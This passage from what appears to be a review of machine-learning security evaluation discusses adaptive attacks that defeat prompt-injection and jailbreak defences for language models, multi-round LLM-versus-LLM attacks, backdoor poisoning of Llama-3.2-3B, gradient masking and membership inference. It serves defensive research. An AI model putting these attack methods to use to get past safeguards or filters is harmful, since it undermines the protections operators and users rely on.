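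*Blind, Not Weak* reports results for 100 requests to one model, Qwen2.5-VL, that show how measuring attacks one at a time can make a defence look more effective than it is. Between the least and the most resistant of three set-ups, the average success rate per attack fell from 26.7% to 10.8%, a reduction of about 60%. The success rate of the whole suite fell from 89% to 68%, a reduction of less than a quarter. False refusals rose from 26% to 64%. An operator might accept that rise in return for the reduction in the average, but probably not for the smaller reduction across the whole suite.

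Even a single named attack can amount to several attacks, because it has settings such as the prompt template or the number of examples. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varied these settings for two families of jailbreak. The best setting in each family failed on some prompts where other settings succeeded. A developer who fixes only what the reported setting exposed may therefore leave a model open to minor variants of the same attack.

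A common way to keep the number of tests manageable is to test only a few attacks of each kind. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, for example, groups similar attacks, picks effective ones to represent each group, and gives every group the same query budget, which makes the comparison fairer. But if variants of one attack break different prompts, testing only a few will understate how many prompts the whole group can break.

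### Attacks that work better together

The worst case per input still assumes that the attacker uses one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the allowed change between two attacks, for example using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. On the CIFAR10 model trained on both attacks, accuracy fell from 65.7% in the worst case per input to 56.0% under the mixed attack. On a similar model for handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

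Mixing doesn't always help the attacker this much. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values, so the effect of mixing two pixel changes falls between the effects of each change at full strength and can't exceed the stronger one. Neural networks behave roughly like linear classifiers close to a given image, and mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This argument doesn't cover rotation, which moves pixels instead of adding to them. Testers can't assume that a model that withstands each attack separately will also withstand combinations.

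Combinations can be more powerful when the attacks act at different stages. Pang and colleagues studied attackers who tamper with both a model and its inputs, which can happen when a developer downloads a ready-made model from an untrusted source. They limited each kind of tampering to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the probability the model gave to the attacker's chosen label. On images of skin lesions, this probability was about 0.25 for altered inputs alone, about 0.4 for a poisoned model alone, and over 0.8 when the attacker optimised the two together.

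The joint attacker could use both attacks up to their limits, so some improvement was expected, but 0.8 is more than the sum of the separate figures. Pang and colleagues count an attack as a success only above a set probability, such as 0.75. By that standard, neither attack would have succeeded on a typical image at these limits when tested separately, and a tester could have passed the system on both.

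An attacker who both alters inputs and poisons the model can also use a little of one kind of tampering to hide the other. On traffic signs, a very small change to the input let the attacker almost halve the poisoned model's effect on other inputs. On CIFAR10, Pang and colleagues found a balance between the two at which two detectors of altered inputs caught 29% and 43% of cases, and a detector of poisoned models caught 29%.

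They then retrained the poisoned skin-lesion model with adversarial training. An ordinary evasion attack on the retrained model succeeded less than 40% of the time. The joint attack succeeded almost 80% of the time, although its changes to the image were at most a thirtieth as large. Testing only the ordinary attack would have made the retraining seem more protective than it was against the joint attack.

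Attacks can also reinforce each other when they have different aims, as poisoning and membership inference usually do. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that poisoning can make membership inference far easier. They chose 250 target images from CIFAR-10 and trained 128 models, each on a random half of the data. Without poisoning, membership inference identified 7% of the targets that were in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those that weren't. With eight poisoned examples added per target, it identified 59% at the same false-positive rate.

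Poisoning increased the risk most for the images that had seemed safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to attack without poisoning, the share identified rose from 0.1% to 43% when four poisoned examples were added per image. Among the 5% that were easiest to attack, 73% were already identified without poisoning, and adding it made little difference. An ordinary privacy test, run without poisoning, would have found almost no risk to the people whose records seemed safest.

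A separate test for poisoning might not have detected the attack either. With up to 4,000 poisoned examples in the training data, enough for all 250 targets, the model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A tester looking for a collapse in accuracy would have seen only this modest decline, and there was no backdoor to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a defence that caps how much any one example can influence training. Testing it only against ordinary membership inference would have been misleading in both directions. A moderate cap barely reduced ordinary membership inference, so it would have seemed nearly useless, yet it greatly weakened the combined attack on chosen targets. With a very strict cap, ordinary membership inference fell close to chance, and the problem would have seemed solved. But poisoning could still raise the attack's success up to threefold, and the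 cap lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### When a single attack is enough

A single attack is often enough to reject a defence. If it succeeds on many inputs, adding more attacks cannot improve the defence's worst-case result. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computing time. They compared a new model after 4,000 queries per image with an established one after 12,000, and the new model already did worse at every attack strength. More queries could only lower its score, so they could reject it after a third of the full number. This assumes that the established model's score is about right, since a better attack might lower that score too.

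Testing against one fixed threat also lets researchers compare defences. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard with a separate ranking for each kind of change, and a collection of more than 80 models for others to test. *RobustBench* describes an earlier comparison that omitted some of the best attacks and sometimes made defences look stronger than they did in their own papers. A shared, strong test prevents this. Such a test usually combines several attacks under one limit, so *RobustBench* fixes the threat model but still lets testers take the worst case for each image within it. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the worst case per image because it avoids inconclusive results in which one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. They add that it makes no sense to rank a defence against ℓ∞ changes and a defence against ℓ0 changes on one scale.

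Results for separate attacks also help developers work out what to repair, which they can't do if they know only that a model fails in the worst case. Dai and colleagues scored each type of attack separately, so they could identify distortions of shape as the hardest to resist.

Broad tests also have weaknesses, most obviously the amount of computation they need. Dai and colleagues limited their benchmark to CIFAR-10 because running every attack on larger models and images took too much computation. *Auto-ART* calls exhaustive testing prohibitive because the work grows with the number of attacks multiplied by the number of strengths. Worst-case scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because a longer list of attacks gives a worse score. An attacker who tries 20 jailbreaks on every request needs about 20 times as many queries as one who tries a single jailbreak, which may be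 unrealistic if the operator blocks suspicious users.

Scoring errors for chatbots can also build up. Suppose an automated judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. A perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 2% of requests when tested with one attack, but on 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, when a failure under at least one of 20 attacks counts. Before trusting a worst-case score over many jailbreaks, testers need to check the requests where only one attack succeeded, since those successes are the most likely to be mistakes.

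Using more attacks also adds little if they are nearly the same. Carlini and colleagues advise against running many close variants of one method, and prefer a short list of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence. The results on jailbreak settings suggest an exception when variants break different inputs. Testers can check for this by recording which inputs each attack breaks in a small sample. If a new attack breaks only inputs that the others already broke, testers can leave it out of the full test of that system without losing much.

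A narrow test is therefore reasonable when the defence claims to stop only one kind of attack, or when the attacker has only one route. When a defence claims to make a model robust in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest that its designers at least try rotations, common image faults such as blurring, and random noise. They also warn against training the model on these tests, because the results would then no longer show how it handles attacks its designers didn't foresee.

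## Why must the attack be adapted to the defence?

A tester can run twenty attacks and still miss a weakness if none of them suits the defence. An attack can fail because the model resists it or because the attack is too weak to expose a flaw that exists, and the recorded success rate is the same in both cases. Real attackers can study a new defence and change their methods, so a tester who wants to know how well the defence will work against them has to design or tune each attack with knowledge of that defence.

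### Masked gradients

Image classifiers provide the clearest examples of defences that pass the test without stopping attackers. Most attacks on these models use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker changes the image a little in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

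A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. PGD then fails and the model looks robust, although an attacker who searches in another way can still succeed.

Masking can happen by accident, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. If y is the correct class, the usual measure of error is −log p_y, and its gradient is

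−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over all classes other than y.

When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Suppose a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, so the same altered images fool the model. But two scores of 2 and 1, which gave the first class a probability of 0.73, become 2,000 and 1,000. The probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

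Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists other reasons gradients can fail: computations that have no usable gradient, random changes to the input or the network, and long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Some developers mask gradients on purpose. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to an image make the network's predictions jump. The jumps make the gradient useless, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, a failed gradient attack doesn't mean that fewer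 altered images can fool the model.

### How testing changed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

In a checklist published a year later, Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is an old rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. They also warn against running well-known attacks with their default settings, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences.

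*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences their developers tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, and found that most added no robustness at all. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general, but they made the selection before knowing the outcome and reported every case.

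Many developers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for their own. Others had made the attack optimise a poor proxy for the model's error, so even perfect optimisation would not have fooled the model. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only tools that researchers already knew.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a harmful interaction between defences. Several developers had combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the pair was stronger than either alone, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If the other defence stops the attack used in adversarial training from finding altered images that fool the model, the model doesn't learn to resist them. A weak attack can therefore make the model less robust during training and then make it look robust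 when it is tested.

Croce and Hein instead built a standard suite, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and a version that needs slightly more computation found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard also uses it as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best accuracy estimate anyone has obtained.

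### Planting a weakness to check the attack

A developer whose attack fails needs some way to tell whether the attack was good enough. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose planting a weakness in the model and checking whether the attack finds it. For a classifier, the check works as follows:

1. Keep the whole defended model except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision.
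2. Take a test image and generate random altered versions of it. Some lie well inside the permitted size of change, and others lie exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the slightly altered versions in one class and the versions at the limit in another. The new layer must get all of them right. Each version at the limit is then a known success for the attacker, because it is a permitted change that flips the decision.
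4. Run the developer's own attack on the modified model, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds any such change. Repeat this for many images. Zimmermann and colleagues count a success rate of at least 95% of images as a pass.
5. Try random changes as well, about as many as the attack used. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack does, the planted weakness was too easy to find and the pass means little.

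Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool the classifier and the detector together. For these defences, the planted changes must be ones that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything on the modified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed version of the test, in which the attack has to find a change that the detector flags. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

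Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the attacks originally used to evaluate thirteen published defences could find a planted weakness. Eleven of the evaluations failed, and stronger attacks can break all thirteen defences. One of the defences had not been broken before the check. Its developers' attack found the planted weakness for only 4% of images because a programming error let part of the model change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and lengthened the search, the attack found every planted weakness, and the accuracy of the real defended model fell from 60% to about 1%.

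An attack that fails the check can miss weaknesses of the kind it is looking for, so its failure against the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. The defence may still be robust, however. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed check to an error in a proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but not refuted. If an attack fails the check but breaks the defence, the break is still valid. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also failed the check, which suggests that even stronger attacks on the defences may exist.

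Passing the check shows only that the attack can find one planted kind of weakness. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the developers had directed a sound attack against the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check can't reveal this error because the modified model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the check was too easy. The check also needs redesigning for models with a different kind of final layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues ask developers of unusual defences to build their own version.

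### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed attacks, using either collections of old jailbreaks or a standard search that they did not adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

The researchers tested twelve published defences of four types: instructions added to the prompt, training against known attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. These included gradient methods, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the scores of its earlier attempts), and a search in which another language model keeps revising the most promising prompts. They also recruited people to attack some of the defences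 by hand.

The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks. The adapted search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

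The table shows results for prompt injection on up to 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The stock attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark, and the adapted search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted search | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
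| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would measure a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON and PIGuard appeared to stop the same attack completely. PIGuard lowered the adapted search's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

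Tests of MELON also directly measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs an agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. On a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

More than 500 people took part in the human attack, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

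Counting submissions instead of scenarios changes the result. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. That reduction may be valuable to an operator who can ban users after a few failed attempts. But some submissions still succeeded, and a single success may be enough if an attacker can reuse it.

Nasr and colleagues don't claim that every possible defence fails. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text could not change the plan in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks. They warn that the rates aren't comparable across all twelve defences, since they followed each defence's original test set-up. They attacked each defence separately, so the rates don't show how well several defences would work together.

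### Persistence or adaptation?

The stock attack in the table had one fixed text, while the search could try hundreds, so some of the gap may come from persistence alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of persistence from that of adaptation. Its benchmark has 21 tasks in which one language model attacks another, such as trying to get a rejected paper accepted or to extract a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts each round with no memory of them. The table shows the share of 315 contests per defender in which the attacker succeeded within a given number of rounds.

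| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, so they aren't upper limits.

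To isolate the effect of adaptation, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts but no memory of earlier attempts or replies. On three of the tasks, attackers with memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it succeeded in none. The sample is small enough that the true success rate without memory could be almost 10%. But the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so learning from the defender's replies mattered here.

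They also saved the prompts from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The saved prompts worked again in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps explain why new defences look strong when they are tested on collections of old attacks, which were adapted to other systems.

Tailoring an attack to the defence doesn't always make it stronger, however. In another experiment, the defender remembered earlier rounds too. Attackers whose instructions took this into account succeeded in 15% of contests, while attackers whose instructions were written for a defender with no memory of them succeeded in 31%. Testers should therefore also run the simpler attacks and report whichever attack works best.

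The results also depend heavily on which model is attacking. Across all three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17% of contests as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Using only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have made every defender look safer. Such results can therefore go out of date when better attacking models appear, even if the defended system stays the same.

### Privacy defences and the most exposed records

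Privacy tests have the same weakness, and averages make it worse. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied membership inference on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, allowing the attack to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members. Against an undefended model, the attack identified about 4% of members overall. They measured the risk to each image separately using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. For the most exposed image, the attack identified membership 99.9% of the time.

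They use an invented defence, "name and shame", to show how badly an average can mislead. It reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. For a data set D with |D| records, any attack on it satisfies

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack appears to identify at most 0.102% of members, which is hardly better than guessing. Adding more records makes the defence look even better, although the named person has no privacy.

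Aerni and colleagues then tested five real defences. One, HAMP, scrambles the confidence levels that a model reports with its answers. The standard attack, which relies on these levels, identified only 2.1% of members. An attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many. As with masked gradients, HAMP hid the signal that the standard attack used but did not remove the leak.

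Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records that resembled the most exposed ones and trained 64 models per defence. The right records to plant depend on the defence. Images with wrong labels are a good default because a model can only learn them by memorising them. But they reveal little about a method that learns mostly without labels, so for that method the researchers planted unusual images instead. Another defence, SELENA, never lets its final model learn about a record from models trained on that record. The attack identified 14% of mislabelled images when they had no duplicates, but 53% when the data could also contain a duplicate of each, because information about one copy leaked through the other.

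With suitable attacks and planted records, the measured leakage was between two and more than fifty times higher than the average over ordinary records. The ranking of the defences also changed. A method that trains its final model only on synthetic images had seemed one of the most private, but it was the second worst at protecting exposed records, with 72% identified. All five defences did worse than differential privacy with so little noise that its mathematical guarantee was meaningless. Those with similar accuracy to it leaked at least 5.5 times as much. These results all come from one collection of small images, so the exact ratios may not apply to medical or financial records, but the bound for "name and shame" holds for any data set.

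### Is adaptive testing practical?

Adaptive tests take a lot of work, are hard to compare and are never complete. Rando and colleagues argue that language models make all three problems worse. An attacker can type anything, so testers have no clearly bounded set of attacks to search. People still write many of the best attacks, which makes the search hard to automate. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test.

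Scoring is a further difficulty because developers can adapt a defence to the test. Rando and colleagues describe a developer who uses the evaluator's automated judge as a filter and blocks every answer it flags as harmful. The evaluator would then score the defence as perfectly safe, even if the judge had missed many harmful answers.

Breaking a weak defence often takes little effort. In the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded. Jain and colleagues needed about 26,000 model calls for all 945 of their contests. Testing a defence that holds up takes more effort, because a tester never knows whether a little more would have broken it. Reporting success at several budgets, as Jain and colleagues do, at least lets readers see how much effort the defence has withstood and whether the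 attack's success rate has levelled off.

Adaptive attacks are harder to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate them, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. Croce and Hein reply in effect that developers who try to follow the guidelines still make mistakes, so the field needs a test that doesn't depend on their skill. Both positions are reasonable if a fixed suite serves as the same minimum test for every defence and an adaptive attack tests the claim that a particular defence works. But adaptive results remain a poor basis for ranking defences, because a low attack success rate may reflect a less skilful tester.

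Fixed tests are no more complete than adaptive ones, and the lower bound they give on the true risk is usually much weaker. Carlini and colleagues think that evaluations against attackers who don't know about the defence have very limited value. Nasr and colleagues are slightly more generous and accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. An operator who mainly faces people copying old jailbreaks can learn something from a fixed test, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence of robustness to determined attackers.

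Adaptive tests can also show that a defence helps. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. An attacker that learned from every reply then succeeded in 26% of contests over six tasks, down from 41%. The paragraph stopped all attacks that relied on invented authority in two of the tasks, but made no difference to the theft of a password, which it wasn't written to prevent.

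Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers say whether they are studying a real-world vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding. For advancing understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, which may be less realistic but let researchers measure progress. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their defence by hand, then make it easy for outsiders to try. They also want companies to give human testers full details of the defences in place, since an attacker may eventually learn them anyway.

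## How does a defence against one risk change the others?

Even an attack well adapted to a defence measures only one risk, usually the one the defence's designers meant to address. Researchers have tried to use a few general causes to predict how a defence affects other risks and defences. They have also tested many combinations.

### Robust training can expose the training data

The best-known side effect is that adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six adversarial training methods and found that the attack worked better with all six than with ordinary training.

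Ordinary training pushes a model towards the right answer on each training image. Adversarial training also does this for slightly altered versions of the image, which gives some images more influence on the finished model. The model's resistance to these alterations tends to carry over poorly to new images, so an attacker can alter an image slightly and check whether the model still gets it right. If it does, the image was more likely to have been in the training data.

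Some invented figures show how this helps the attacker. Suppose half of the attacker's images come from the training data, and the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model answers correctly. If the model is right on a share A of members and a share B of non-members, the share of correct guesses is

(A + 1 − B)/2.

If an ordinary model is right on 100% of its training images and 95% of new ones, the attacker guesses correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A robustly trained model might be right on 90% of altered training images but only 50% of altered new ones. An attacker who uses altered images would then guess correctly 70% of the time.

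Song and colleagues found that the leak depended on how well the robustness carried over to new images, the size of the change the model had to withstand, and the model's capacity (roughly its number of parameters). The usual attack uses only the model's confidence on unaltered images, so they also devised two attacks that exploit the structure of robust models. Testers therefore need to adapt their attacks to the defence even when they measure a risk the defence wasn't meant to affect.

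### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that side effects like this one have two underlying causes, overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns single records. For a record i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, they define it as

mem(i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is in the training data] − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is left out].

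If a model labels an odd photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 30% when not, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.65. A model can memorise without overfitting. In a small artificial example, Duddu and colleagues trained a network that did equally well on training data and new data but had memorised training records close to its decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to the other.

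A defence may increase memorisation, reduce it or depend on it, and each of these can change how well other attacks work. For example, developers remove outliers to counter poisoning, but these are also the records that models memorise most. A model retrained without them memorises other records instead, which become easier to identify. Differential privacy reduces memorisation but can leave training records closer to the decision boundary, so smaller changes to an input fool the model. Group fairness methods, which make a model treat demographic groups alike, can lead it to memorise records from minority groups, exposing people in those groups to membership inference.

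Duddu and colleagues break the two causes down into eight factors, such as the size of the training data and the model's capacity. They use earlier studies to record how each factor relates to each defence's effectiveness and each attack's success. Their guideline predicts that a defence increases a risk if the defence's effectiveness and the attack's success both rise or both fall as a shared factor increases, and that it decreases the risk if one rises while the other falls.

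The table applies the guideline to adversarial training and membership inference, which share six factors.

| Factor | More effective adversarial training goes with | Easier membership inference goes with | Predicted effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | More data | Less data | Lower |
| Classes with few examples | Fewer | More | Lower |
| Reliance on features that stay informative when the data change | More | Less | Lower |
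| Difference between responses to training records and new ones | Larger | Larger | Higher |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Larger | Smaller | Lower |
| Model capacity | Larger | Larger | Higher |

Four of the six factors wrongly suggest a lower risk. The guideline gives the correct answer only if its user decides that the difference in responses matters most. Duddu and colleagues advise this for most inference attacks, because these attacks exploit that difference directly. They also point out that some other factors, such as the size of the training set, stay constant when a developer adds a defence, so they can't explain a change in risk. Their approach is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend on expert judgement, and an expert who already knows the result can usually find a factor that fits it. Duddu and colleagues don't claim to have an exact algorithm,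 and they list eleven pairs of defence and risk for which the guideline gives no dependable answer.

### Two new predictions

A better test of the conjecture is to predict effects that nobody has measured. Duddu and colleagues found 14 unexplored pairs of defence and risk. They tested two, which they chose because they already had convenient code. Both experiments used census records and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

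They predicted that group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, because a fair model's answers differ less between groups. They also expected the effect to fade as the number of input attributes grew. With ten attributes, fairness training raised the average reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the error barely changed.

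They also predicted that publishing explanations would reveal more about the make-up of the training data. An explanation here lists how much each attribute influenced an answer. The attacker tried to tell from explanations alone whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 attributes and one common explanation method, the attack was right 81% of the time. With 35 attributes, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Larger networks leaked more than smaller ones, again as predicted.

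Both predictions came true, but random guesses of "increase" or "decrease" would both be right a quarter of the time. The correct predictions about attributes and capacity add some support. The experiment on explanations compared the attack with random guessing, not with an attack on the same model's ordinary answers, so it shows that explanations leak information but not how much they leak beyond those answers. Duddu and colleagues say that their framework suggests correlation, not causation.

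### Measuring side effects directly

The alternative is to measure each side effect, and Waheed and colleagues built their software library, AMULET, to do this. A tester first trains a model without defences, runs an attack for each risk, and checks the results against published ones. The tester then trains the same kind of model with a defence, usually at several strengths, and reruns the attacks for the other risks. Waheed and colleagues repeat each experiment five or ten times. In their tests on images and census records, they generally treat a change as insignificant if it is under five percentage points or within one standard error.

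Waheed and colleagues used this procedure to test whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a hidden attribute such as race. On census records, the attack's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, which is below their threshold. On photographs of faces, it rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one strength of training but only to 67.8% at the next. The standard errors were several points wide, so the rise may be noise. The defence also hardly worked, with the model classifying only 33% of altered photographs correctly at the strength with the largest rise, so the test can't show much about the defence's side effects. Waheed and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

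The choice of score can also change the result. Waheed and colleagues tested model theft by imitation, measuring how often the stolen copy agreed with the original. On the face photographs, agreement rose from 88% to almost 100% as adversarial training became stronger, and they suggest that such training may make theft easier. But the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66% over the same range, so the copy was closer to a less accurate model. The comparison also did not include an undefended model. In a separate experiment in the paper, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals on these photographs 95% of the time, more often than copies of adversarially trained models did at three of the four training strengths.

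Waheed and colleagues' clearest result concerns differential privacy and backdoors. Differential privacy limits each training record's influence, so it might also weaken a backdoor that relies on a few poisoned records. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which they trained on 67,349 examples to classify text by sentiment. The table shows how often the backdoor trigger produced the attacker's label. A smaller ε means stricter privacy.

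| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training appeared to almost eliminate the backdoor with 67 poisoned records but appeared to do nothing with 3,367, so testing only one of these amounts would be misleading. The mathematical guarantee covers single records and weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Private training also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

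ONION, a filter meant to remove backdoor triggers from text, kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% however many records were poisoned. An operator worried about backdoors therefore shouldn't rely on a privacy defence instead of the filter. But both tests used a single fixed trigger word, so they don't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

### When one defence undoes another

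A defence can also weaken other defences. For example, a tool that removes backdoors can also remove a watermark. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined methods for proving ownership of a model or data set with either differential privacy or training against evasion, and several pairs conflicted. They tried relaxing the settings of both defences, but found none at which both worked well. Another approach avoided the conflict between ownership checks and differential privacy, but not the one between ownership checks and training against evasion.

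The results depended on how the ownership check worked. According to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, which reviews these results, watermarks made from backdoors failed when combined with either differential privacy or adversarial training. Szyller and Asokan also tested a fingerprint, which checks a suspect model for signs that it learned from the owner's data, without planting anything in the owner's model. The fingerprint still worked with either defence.

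*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* turns such findings into a procedure, Def\Con, which predicts whether two defences conflict without any experiment. The developer answers up to four questions:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the defence applied second change the whole model or all the training data? If it does, it will probably override the first defence, so predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing at all, predict no conflict.
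3. Does the defence applied first make use of a weakness, as a watermark may use a backdoor? If it doesn't, predict no conflict. If it does, go to question 4.
4. Does the second defence reduce that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If it does, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict none.

One example is a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training. The two defences act at different stages, since the watermark goes into the data before training. But the watermark depends on a backdoor, and adversarial training tends to suppress backdoors as a side effect. The procedure therefore predicts the conflict that Szyller and Asokan had found.

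### How often is Def\Con right?

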